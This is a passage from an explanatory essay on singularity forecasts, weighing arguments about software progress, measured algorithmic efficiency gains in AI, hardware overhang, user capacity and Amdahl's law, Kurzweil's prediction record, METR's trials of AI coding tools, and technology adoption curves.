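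Kurzweil's reply on lock-in is weaker. Lanier had also applied the term to transport, and Kurzweil answered that transport had stopped improving because communication now met many of the same needs, which left little pressure for a new technology. He also asked why, if a complex support system necessarily caused lock-in, it had not stopped the Internet from expanding. But Lanier's claim was that foundations are hard to replace, and a network can grow a millionfold without replacing them. The Internet has done roughly that, using basic protocols that engineers designed in the 1970s and early 1980s.

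Kurzweil conceded more to Lanier about the speed of software progress than the tone of their exchange suggests. He estimated that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power a dollar could buy doubled every year. In his own experience, three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. That is roughly a twelvefold gain, or a doubling every seven years. Both trends are exponential, but over thirty years at Kurzweil's rates, processing power per dollar grows a billionfold while programmers become only 32 times as productive.

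Kurzweil did not think this gap would delay the singularity for long, because he expected researchers to copy the brain's methods rather than write an intelligent program line by line. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and used the result to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He also relied on what he called self-organising methods, such as neural networks, which develop complicated behaviour without anyone having to specify it and are therefore less brittle.

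### Allen's complexity brake

Ten years later, Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the plan to copy the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate one without understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, but they saw reason to expect a slowdown, which they called the complexity brake. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look reveals more variation, in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

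Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments of *The Singularity Is Near*. He repeated an argument he had made against Lanier, that the human genome contains too little information to specify trillions of separate brain connections. In 2001 he had put its useful content at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He reasoned that the genome must therefore describe a fairly simple process that generates the brain's complexity, and that the same patterns must repeat many times. He also cited evidence that better algorithms had contributed more than faster processors to some kinds of computing.

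The argument from the genome limits the length of the recipe for a brain but not the time scientists will need to find it, since a short program can produce behaviour that is very hard to work back from. Allen and Greaves could be right about neuroscience and still be wrong about AI, because engineers have since made the most progress by the third route, building large networks from scratch without a detailed understanding of the brain. Kurzweil mainly defended a plan that the field did not follow. His passing remark about self-organising methods describes current AI much better.

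### Bloated products and faster algorithms

Much of this debate conflates the claim that software products are bloated, unreliable and hard to change with the claim that algorithms improve slowly, so that a computer needs nearly as many operations to do a given task as it did ten years ago. Lanier and Wirth had good evidence for the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. A slow, bloated program can contain an excellent algorithm, and the tasks that programs do also change. The 1995 text editors Wirth discussed did more than those of 1970, so their size is weak evidence of how efficiently they did the same work.

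Researchers test the second claim by holding the task fixed. The best-known example, which Kurzweil cited against Allen, appears in a 2010 report on computing research by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It comes from Martin Grötschel, a German mathematician who works on optimisation. He took a production planning problem in linear programming, a method for finding the best way to divide limited resources among competing uses. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, the calculation would have taken 82 years. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Over those fifteen years, therefore, processor speed doubled every eighteen months and the efficiency of the algorithms doubled roughly every year.

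A single planning problem may overstate software's progress, because linear programming is valuable enough to industry that many capable people have worked on it. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), by the researcher Katja Grace, covers a wider range: logical satisfiability problems, the games of chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems including linear programming, and machine learning. The data were often noisy, but gains from algorithms, counted in doublings, were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Where hardware had made a task a thousand times faster, which is about ten doublings, better algorithms had added another five to ten, making it a further 32 to 1,000 times faster. The gains from algorithms came in many small steps, with few sudden jumps.

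The algorithms Grace studied improved far faster than one would expect from Lanier's essay, but most improved more slowly than processors.

### Measuring algorithmic progress in AI

In AI, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If that amount falls to a third in a year, progress is 3x a year. In an early measurement, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI compared later networks with AlexNet, the image recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. They found that by 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute, which is about 1.7x a year. A later estimate for computer vision, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses as its baseline, is about 2.5x a year.

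The standard estimate of software progress in language models, 3x a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, which covered models from 2012 to 2023. Two estimates from December 2025 are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt first with the problem that AI tests soon become too easy, so that no single test covers a long period. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place every model and every test on one scale. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, and its predicted score rises towards 100% or falls towards zero as the two move apart. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

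C = k · ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models trained with the same recipe at different sizes share the same b, so the differences between them give k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

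The other estimate, Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, uses a simpler method. Scher chose a level of ability, measured by an average of ten tests, and looked for each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He drew a line through those models and took its slope as the rate of progress. Repeating this at thirteen levels, for models from 2023 to 2025, gave a median of 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more was about 60x.

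| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | 2012–2023, initial training only | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Most capable models, excluding those known to learn from larger ones | 6x (range 1–50x) |
| Ho and colleagues, lines through similar models | Models of similar ability | 10x (range 2–400x) |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025, cheapest model at each level | 16x |
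| MIRI, weighted average | The same | about 60x |

### Why the estimates run from 3x to 60x

The lowest and highest figures describe different things. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have put much more effort into post-training, which includes teaching models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that early reasoning models alone brought a gain of roughly 10x on some tests.

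Scher's figure also measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an ability that some model already has. This is easier than reaching it for the first time, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT for 3% of the compute, a figure that leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models. Scher kept them because later developers will have earlier models to learn from. That is reasonable for estimating how soon many groups will be able to build what one group has now. But a singularity forecast depends on how fast the most capable models improve, and catch-up probably overstates that rate.

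Some of the apparent saving in training compute is offset when the models are used, because reasoning models need more compute for each answer. None of these estimates count that extra compute. In one of Scher's comparisons, the Chinese company Alibaba released a small Qwen3 model about seven and a half months after a much larger Qwen2.5 model. The small model needed about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests, but it costs more to use because it writes so much before it answers. Developers may also train newer models with the tests in mind, which raises their scores more than their usefulness.

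The remaining spread comes from thin data. Scher's slopes run from 2x a year to 30,000x, and without the level of ability that produced the highest slope, his weighted average falls from about 60x to about 25x. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with far less compute. xAI had used more compute than it needed, and as Scher points out, nobody made a tenfold improvement in algorithms during that week. Removing both Grok 3 and one Llama model, which a critic suspected were behind the whole result, lowers the average only to 44x and leaves the median at 16x. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

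Ho and colleagues' method depends just as heavily on a few models, because k is estimated from only twelve. Two of the three Llama families imply progress of 4x and 5x a year, and the third implies 20x. When k is low, extra compute did little to improve a family, so the calculation attributes more of the overall improvement to algorithms. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it has a large effect on the estimate.

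Even the 3x figure may be too high, because it rests on the assumption that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the developers with the best algorithms also buy the most compute, it is hard to separate the effects of the two statistically. Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, calculated that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

The best guess in Epoch AI's essay, which allows for all stages of training, is that AI software improves about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Even the lower end is faster than the roughly 1.3x a year that Cotra assumed for computing power per dollar, so the claim that algorithms improve slowly looks wrong for AI. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the most capable models gained 0.55 units of ability a year. Their main estimate suggests that better algorithms and data would have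 produced about 0.3 of those units without any increase in compute.

### Gains that appear only at scale

That division assumes that hardware and software contribute separately. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by looking for the innovations behind the total efficiency gain. The 2024 study's figures put that gain at 22,000x for language models between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Their product was 21.7x, but models with all the innovations gained only 7.9x. Even after adding innovations from other studies, they could account for less than 100x in small models.

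They found most of the missing gain in changes that become more valuable as models grow. The largest was the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A new design's advantage grows with compute if its scaling law has a larger exponent b, meaning its errors fall faster as compute increases. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(b_new/b_old). If the new exponent is 25% larger, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the new design's advantage by 10^0.25, or about 1.8.

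In the experiments, Transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of 77. By 2023, the combined gain from all the changes that could be accounted for was 3,360x. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data produced 88% of the doublings in that gain.

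On this account, two inventions produce much of the progress that looks like a steady supply of new algorithms, and their benefits grow each year because developers keep buying more compute. If compute budgets stopped growing, measured software progress would slow. A review of the field's history, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, similarly found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop the most important advances and confirm that they worked. Lanier and Kurzweil both compared software and hardware trends as if each would continue without the other, which now seems doubtful for AI.

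However, the evidence comes from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments with at most about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated the results to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as many. They also left out improvements in post-training and most of those in data. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data may explain much of the progress. It also notes that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which two inventions from before 2023 would not explain very well.

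### Why slow software could make the change more sudden

People who call software the bottleneck usually expect the singularity to come later. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that it is a mistake to assume it would also come more gradually. They began with the familiar argument that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI, and asked what would follow if the hardware arrived on time but the software did not.

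Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, explains why software might not keep pace with hardware. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved to match. He suspected that the field depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand people could do in ten years.

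If the software arrives early, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as any project can afford. Its owners will not be able to run many copies or make it much faster, so the supply of hardware will limit further growth. If the software arrives late, chips will have become cheaper, creating what Shulman and Sandberg call a hardware overhang. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years after a computer as powerful as a brain became affordable. The same money will then pay for about a thousand copies from the first day, all able to work on the next improvement. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity. He also considered a late singularity more dangerous, because years of disappointing results would leave societies unprepared.

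The argument gives no estimate of how likely any of this is, since it starts from the assumption that human-level machines would start an intelligence explosion. The measurements since 2010 also make a long wait for software look less likely, at least in AI. Developers already train their largest models with about as much compute as they can pay for, so not much hardware is sitting unused for lack of the right software idea.

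But modern machine learning produces another kind of overhang. Sandberg assumed that the first AI would strain the computer it ran on, whereas today training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A developer who completed the 10³³ operations of Cotra's middle anchor in four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, would have computers that perform 10²⁶ operations a second. If each copy of the finished system needed 10¹⁶ operations a second, as Cotra estimates, those computers could run ten billion copies at once, even if the software had arrived as soon as the hardware allowed.

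## Usability and the fixed capacity of users

Faster chips and better algorithms increase what a computer can do, but someone usually has to tell it what to do and judge the result. These users don't read or learn any faster, or concentrate any better, than they did in 1980. Around 2000, several specialists in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, argued that users' limited capacity had become the main obstacle to getting more out of computers.

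Unlike Lanier and Allen, who were writing about the singularity, William Buxton, Steven Pemberton and Thomas Landauer were complaining about the design of ordinary products. Their argument matters to a singularity forecast mainly if people have to use the new machines before the predicted change can happen.

### Buxton's threshold of frustration

In April 1981 Xerox introduced the Star 8010, the first commercial computer with windows, icons and a mouse. It already had email, a local network and a laser printer. In *Less is More (More or Less)*, Buxton (2001) reported that most computer users, including professionals, could not tell from a photograph of the Star which decade it came from. He saw no significant progress since 1981 in the conceptual design of the personal computer, and thought the Star might even have been easier to use than its successors. Apple's iMac had a colourful new case,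 but its screen looked essentially the same.

Buxton thought the Star's quality was part of the problem, because a really good design, such as the graphical interface or the QWERTY keyboard, becomes established and prevents new designs from replacing it, while bad designs are easy to replace. This resembles Lanier's idea of lock-in, although Lanier blamed old code and Buxton blamed habit.

Buxton's main argument uses three lines on a graph. The first is Moore's law, which he simplifies to mean that there will be more technology tomorrow than today. The second, which he "immodestly" calls Buxton's law, is that the functions manufacturers promise will grow in proportion to the first. The third is "God's law", that human capacity is limited and does not increase over time, so its line is flat. A line that keeps rising must eventually cross this flat one, at a level he calls the threshold of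 frustration, or the complexity barrier.

People will not use any function above the threshold, so it "does not exist in human terms", even if the manufacturer can demonstrate it or the customer bought the machine for it. Buxton expected readers to object that they knew someone who could use such functions. He answered that every transaction has a cost, and that a business with excessive costs will fail even if some customers can afford them.

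Buxton believed that computers had reached the threshold or were about to. As evidence he pointed to the computer section of a typical bookshop, where manuals with a useful life of about six months had crowded out books of lasting value. Half seriously, he proposed measuring the quality of design in any field by dividing the shelf space for books on using its software by the space for books on the field itself. *Less Is More* (Fischer, Eden and Dick, 2010), a set of lecture notes on Buxton's essay, gives Microsoft Word and Photoshop as examples of programs with so many features that most people know only a few. Users may not know that a tool exists, how to reach it or when it would help.

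Buxton's graphs are sketches without measurements, and God's law proves less than it seems to. Suppose a person can put a total effort H into learning and operating tools, and each function takes an effort e. The number of functions that the person can use is then

n = H / e

God's law fixes H but not e. Someone with 100 hours can learn 100 functions that take an hour each, or 1,000 that take six minutes each. If designers halved e every ten years, the number of functions people could use would double every ten years, even though their brains stayed the same. Buxton's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that functions are not getting easier to use, or not fast enough. His evidence for this premise is the comparison with the Star, which therefore matters more to his argument than the graph does.

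The comparison is good evidence about how the screen looked, but weaker evidence about how much effort the computer took to use. By 2001 a person could find a document on the other side of the world by typing a few words into a search engine, in a window that a Star user would have recognised. Much of what had made this easier would not show in a photograph of the screen.

Buxton thought designers could reduce the effort. A general tool such as a kitchen knife does many jobs moderately well, and a potato peeler does one job better. A set of specialised tools would do everything well, but the user would have to manage all of them, and their combined complexity would soon exceed the threshold. Networked tools could avoid this by handling some of the coordination themselves. In his example, a phone in a car turns down the stereo when a call comes in, then sends the caller's voice to the speaker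 nearest the driver, who only has to say "answer".

Buxton also praised the Palm Pilot, a pocket organiser that succeeded after a decade of failed competitors. Its designers had set targets for what users could do with it, such as finding an address faster than in a paper address book. He expected devices to diverge into many specialised products, much as a water supply ends in sinks, showers and fire hydrants, but the smartphone combined a phone, a camera, a map and a music player in one object. Its apps do resemble his specialised tools, since most do one job and hide the rest of the machine.

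### Productivity and the speed of machines

In *The Power of Two*, Pemberton (2004), a researcher at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, compared how fast computers and their users had improved. He assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months at a constant price, which made them about 10,000 times faster over the twenty years since the first Macintosh. He asked whether users had become "equivalently more productive" and answered that, except for people who render images by computer, they surely had not. Some of the extra power went into drawing more pixels, and much of it went unused because most computers are idle most of the time.

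His example was programmers, most of whom still used languages from the 1970s, or languages with a similar structure, designed to make the best use of scarce hardware. He thought their only real gain in productivity since then had come from faster compiling. He knew of a few researchers whose languages let them work ten times faster but made the computer do ten times more work. He wanted designers to do the same for everyone, using idle computing power to "take the load off" people.

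Pemberton offered no measurements. At the rate Kurzweil estimated, programmers would have become about ten times as productive over the same twenty years, which is still only a thousandth of Pemberton's figure for the machines.

It is less clear that poor usability explains the gap. An office worker who wrote ten letters a day in 1984 had no reason to write 100,000 a day in 2004, however good the software. People want a limited amount of most things, and a faster machine soon provides it.

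Landauer, a psychologist who had worked for much of his career at the research laboratories of the American telephone system, made a broader case in his book *The Trouble with Computers* (1995). He asked why American firms had spent so heavily on computers in the 1970s and 1980s while productivity grew slowly, especially in services. He distinguished automation, in which the machine does a whole task, such as calculating a payroll or connecting a phone call, from what he called augmentation, in which it helps a person with work such as writing or managing. Automation had brought large gains, but he thought augmentation had achieved little because computer makers did not find out what people needed or test whether they could use the result. He proposed watching real users, measuring how long they took and how many mistakes they made, and revising the design until both fell.

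American productivity growth sped up soon after the book appeared. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) attributes the acceleration to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, and says it lasted about fifteen years. Landauer's diagnosis may have been right for the 1980s, but the obstacle was evidently not permanent. His distinction between automation and augmentation has aged better, because it shows that users' limits restrict augmentation much more than automation.

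### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, published the argument behind this distinction in 1967. He was writing about computers with many processors, but the arithmetic is the same for any job that a machine can speed up only in part. If p is the share of the original time that the machine's part takes, and the machine does that part s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

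As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). Suppose a job takes ten hours, and a person has to spend two of them reading and checking the work. Then p is 0.8, and the job can never be done more than five times as fast.

| Speed-up of the machine's part | Time for the whole job | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 1x |
| 2x | 6 hours | 1.7x |
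| 10x | 2 hours 48 minutes | 3.6x |
| 100x | 2 hours 5 minutes | 4.8x |
| 1,000x | just over 2 hours | 4.98x |
| Infinite | 2 hours | 5x |

If a job takes eight hours on a machine, doubling the machine's speed saves four hours. Going from 100 to 200 times the original speed saves less than three minutes. The two doublings look identical on a forecaster's chart, but the person doing the job would probably not notice the second.

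John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that the formula holds the size of the job fixed, while people with faster machines tend to take on larger jobs. Taking on a larger job helps only if the person's part grows more slowly than the machine's. Someone who asks for a program ten times as long and has to read all of it has ten times as much to read, so their output per hour still can't rise more than fivefold.

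The formula also assumes that the person's part still takes two hours. Checking someone else's work can take longer than checking one's own, because the reader has to reconstruct the reasoning. Once the machine is fast, the gain depends almost entirely on how long the person takes. If the machine finished its part instantly but checking took twice as long, the job would take four hours and the gain would be 2.5x. If better tools halved the checking time instead, the job would take one hour and the gain would be 10x.

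### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil can be tested on this point because he predicted how people would use computers as well as how fast computers would be. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 2009 predictions himself. Of the 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a couple of years, for a total of 86%. He judged 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

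The table sorts some of these predictions into forecasts of hardware and forecasts of use, with his grades and the evidence he gave.

| Prediction for 2009 | Type | His grade | His evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second | Hardware | Correct | A $500 graphics card reaches 0.9 trillion at its peak |
| Supercomputers perform 20 million billion per second | Hardware | Essentially correct | One exceeds a million billion, and IBM is building one that will reach 20 |
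| People create most text by dictation | Use | Partially correct | A dictation app became popular in December 2009 |
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | Use | Correct | Music players, cameras and phones count as computers |
| Clothing and jewellery commonly contain personal computers | Use | Correct | People carry devices in pockets and clip music players to their sleeves |
| People commonly use translating telephones | Use | Essentially correct | Translation apps for phones went on sale in 2009 |

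Kurzweil's grades for his hardware predictions are slightly generous. The supercomputer fell short of his prediction by a factor of almost twenty, though at the growth rates of the time that meant a delay of only a few years. His grades for predictions about use are much more generous, because he repeatedly treats a product's existence as proof that people commonly use it. He counts a phone in a jacket pocket as a computer "embedded in clothing", which few readers in 1999 would have taken the phrase to mean. He admits that dictation did not produce the majority of text. He also predicted that deaf people would commonly use portable machines to transcribe speech. He says the technology existed, but its maker had not yet tried to sell it to them.

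Some of his forecasts of use succeeded. He predicted that people would mainly use portable computers, and worldwide sales of laptops overtook those of desktops in 2008. He also predicted that most telephone calls would be wireless, and by 2009 mobile phone users outnumbered users of fixed lines almost four to one. Both technologies let people do familiar things in more places, whereas dictation required them to change how they wrote, and often to speak aloud near other people.

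Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, collected independent grades of Kurzweil's predictions and described his method in the post *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers separately shuffled lists. They made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false, and allowed Kurzweil two extra years, to 2011. They were to read each statement as someone in 1999 would have, and give vague wording no benefit of the doubt. A prediction had to be one that a person could have acted on at the time.

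In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong reported that one group of volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a website for volunteers, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was a very poor judge of his own record but an acceptable forecaster, because his predictions were specific enough that even 30% was well above chance.

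The percentages depend heavily on how the scorer divides the text. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which Kurzweil listed 108 predictions from the same book and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct. One of Armstrong's volunteers described splitting a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads would still be conventional. He marked the first half false and the second half true, so an ambitious prediction that failed and a safe one that succeeded cancelled out. Luu graded much more strictly in *Futurist predictions* and gave Kurzweil 7%.

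The predictions for 2019 did worse. In a second round in 2020, Armstrong's volunteers rated 24% of 105 statements true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* One failed prediction was that phone calls would include three-dimensional images so realistic that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

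Kurzweil's hardware predictions for 2019 did not hold up, as they should have if critics were right that forecasters follow the hardware and neglect the users. He had expected a computer costing a few thousand dollars to match the brain, at 20 million billion calculations per second. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second, too few by a factor of about 1,800. That is a shortfall of almost eleven doublings, so at 18 months per doubling the prediction was some sixteen years early. Graphics cards of the kind Kurzweil had counted for 2009 offered better value, but not enough to close the gap. *Halfway to the Singularity* adds that in 2023, on Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast.

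A reader of Armstrong's results argued that Kurzweil's predictions about software had done better than those about hardware and biology. By 2020 people could hold a conversation through a translation app or wear glasses that captioned speech. The reader doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 from the speech recognition of the time. This is one person's view, and the published totals do not separate predictions by category. But it fits Kurzweil's large error on hardware, and it suggests that he was often right about what software would eventually do and wrong about how soon people would use it regularly.

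Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. *Halfway to the Singularity* presents this as a result of the second round, but Armstrong only suggested it, and his volunteers had graded a different list. Even if it is true, the correction to Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI depends on how his forecasts are wrong. The date becomes 2039 if he is always ten years early, but 2059 if change takes twice as long as he expects, because the thirty years from 1999 become sixty.

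Kurzweil regards such delays as minor. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Kurzweil writes that if a computer passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision of the future would still be essentially correct. That is reasonable for a forecast decades ahead, provided the delay is a few years and does not grow with the length of the forecast.

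### Trials with software developers

Pemberton used programmers as his example, and researchers now have more evidence on them than on any other users. AI coding tools do roughly what he asked for, using a great deal of computing power to turn a short description into working code.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

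The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The estimate is imprecise because there were only sixteen developers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 39% longer.

The tools must have added work, because under Amdahl's law speeding up one part of a job never lengthens the rest. Developers had to write instructions, wait for the answers, then read and correct them, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. They also knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help and more reasons to reject it. The result might not apply to beginners or to new projects.

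The first trial's result also doesn't describe current tools. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

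METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even if they were paid, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but it could not tell from its data how much, and it decided to change the trial's design.

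A trial of single tasks also can't show what happens to a project afterwards. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The adopters produced far more code at first, but the increase faded within about two months. Code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic quality checks also rose, and stayed higher. The study links this to the later slowdown, since developers have to understand complicated code before they can change it. Unlike METR's trial, the study was not randomised, so projects may have adopted Cursor just as they were entering a busy period.

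The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the widest gap between activity and results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% in their study, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law gives a rough explanation. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast but releases come out only 1.3 times as fast, then writing code was about 36% of the work of a release. On that assumption, even instant coding would make releases less than 1.6 times as fast.

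The calculation is only illustrative, because 180% is the top of a range and releases differ in size. But it suggests caution about Clark's figure for the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. Lines of code measure the part of the work that AI speeds up most. Surveys of whether firms use AI have a similar weakness, since they do not measure what firms gain from it.

### Plain-language interfaces and autonomous agents

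The usual reply to Buxton is that AI finally reduces the effort each function requires. Someone who can describe what they want in ordinary words does not need to know that a feature exists or which menu contains it. This deals with two of the problems that Fischer and colleagues list, and it lets a person use thousands of functions without a manual. In the formula, e falls sharply while H stays the same.

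Plain language makes it easier to ask software for something, but it does little to help users check the result. A spreadsheet's sum function returns the sum, but a user who asks a language model to analyse the accounts gets an answer that is probably right and has to decide whether to rely on it. METR's first trial suggests that checking can take more effort than asking in plain language saves.

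Kurzweil forecasts that people will merge with machines, through what *Halfway to the Singularity* describes as a connection between brain and computer with millions of channels. This would remove the limit on users' capacity that God's law describes. But the merger is part of the outcome he is forecasting, so it can't also explain how users with ordinary brains would keep up in the years before.

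Autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out a long series of steps without supervision, could avoid the limit set by the user's capacity. They move work from Landauer's second category, augmentation, into his first. If an agent completes a job that would take a skilled person 12 hours, and the user spends 15 minutes on the instructions and 45 minutes checking the result, the user becomes 12 times as productive. This gain has no fixed limit if the user still spends only an hour as jobs get longer, but it is still limited to 5x if checking always takes a fifth of the original time.

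How much of the checking a computer can do for the user depends on the work. A computer can verify a formal proof of any length and test whether a program gives the right output for known cases, but it can't so easily establish that the program does what the customer needed or that a legal argument will persuade a court. METR usually states its time horizons at a success rate of 50%, and an agent that fails half the time saves the user little work if checking each result means redoing the job.

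Developers can also have one AI system check another. If this cut the human share of a job from 20% to 5%, Amdahl's limit would rise from 5x to 20x, and at 1% it would be 100x. But with each reduction, people would act on more work that no person has examined. How much they leave unexamined probably depends more on how serious a mistake would be than on how fast the machine is. A developer can undo a bad change to a website much more easily than a surgeon can undo an operation.

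## How quickly people and firms take up new technology

Even an AI agent that needs almost no supervision changes nothing at a firm that doesn't use it. Kurzweil, a singularity forecaster, charted how long Americans took to adopt earlier inventions and concluded that adoption was speeding up along with the technology. Critics doubt his measurements and add that using a technology a little is very different from reorganising work around it.

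### The logistic curve and the depth of use

The share of people or firms that use a successful new technology usually follows an S-curve. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. He described each state's curve by when it began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. The usual explanation for the shape is that people learn about a technology from those who already have it. Adoption is therefore slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slows again when few people are left to persuade.

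If p is the share of users and K is the ceiling, then

p = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the time when p reaches half of the ceiling, and r measures how fast the technology spreads. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds that a randomly chosen firm uses the technology, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially at the rate r. The share therefore takes as long to rise from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%, because the odds increase ninefold each time. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling can estimate r from two observations and calculate when the share will reach any level below that ceiling.

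The share of users and the depth of use can lag decades behind first use, the date when anyone in a country or firm begins to use a technology. A firm where one employee asked a chatbot to shorten an email and a firm that has handed its customer service to AI each count as one user. Depth can keep growing long after the share of users has reached its maximum.

### Kurzweil's chart of mass use

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted how many years passed between an invention and its use by a quarter of Americans. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31, television 26, the personal computer 16, the mobile phone 13 and the web 7. He wrote that the time people needed to adopt a new paradigm was then halving every decade.

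The chart can be used to answer the objection that adoption has to level off, since the time each new invention takes to spread can keep shrinking. In his 2001 reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil argued that as the limits of one technology become apparent, the pressure to find its successor grows. If each wave of adoption took half as long as the last and began when the last one ended, infinitely many waves would fit into a finite period.

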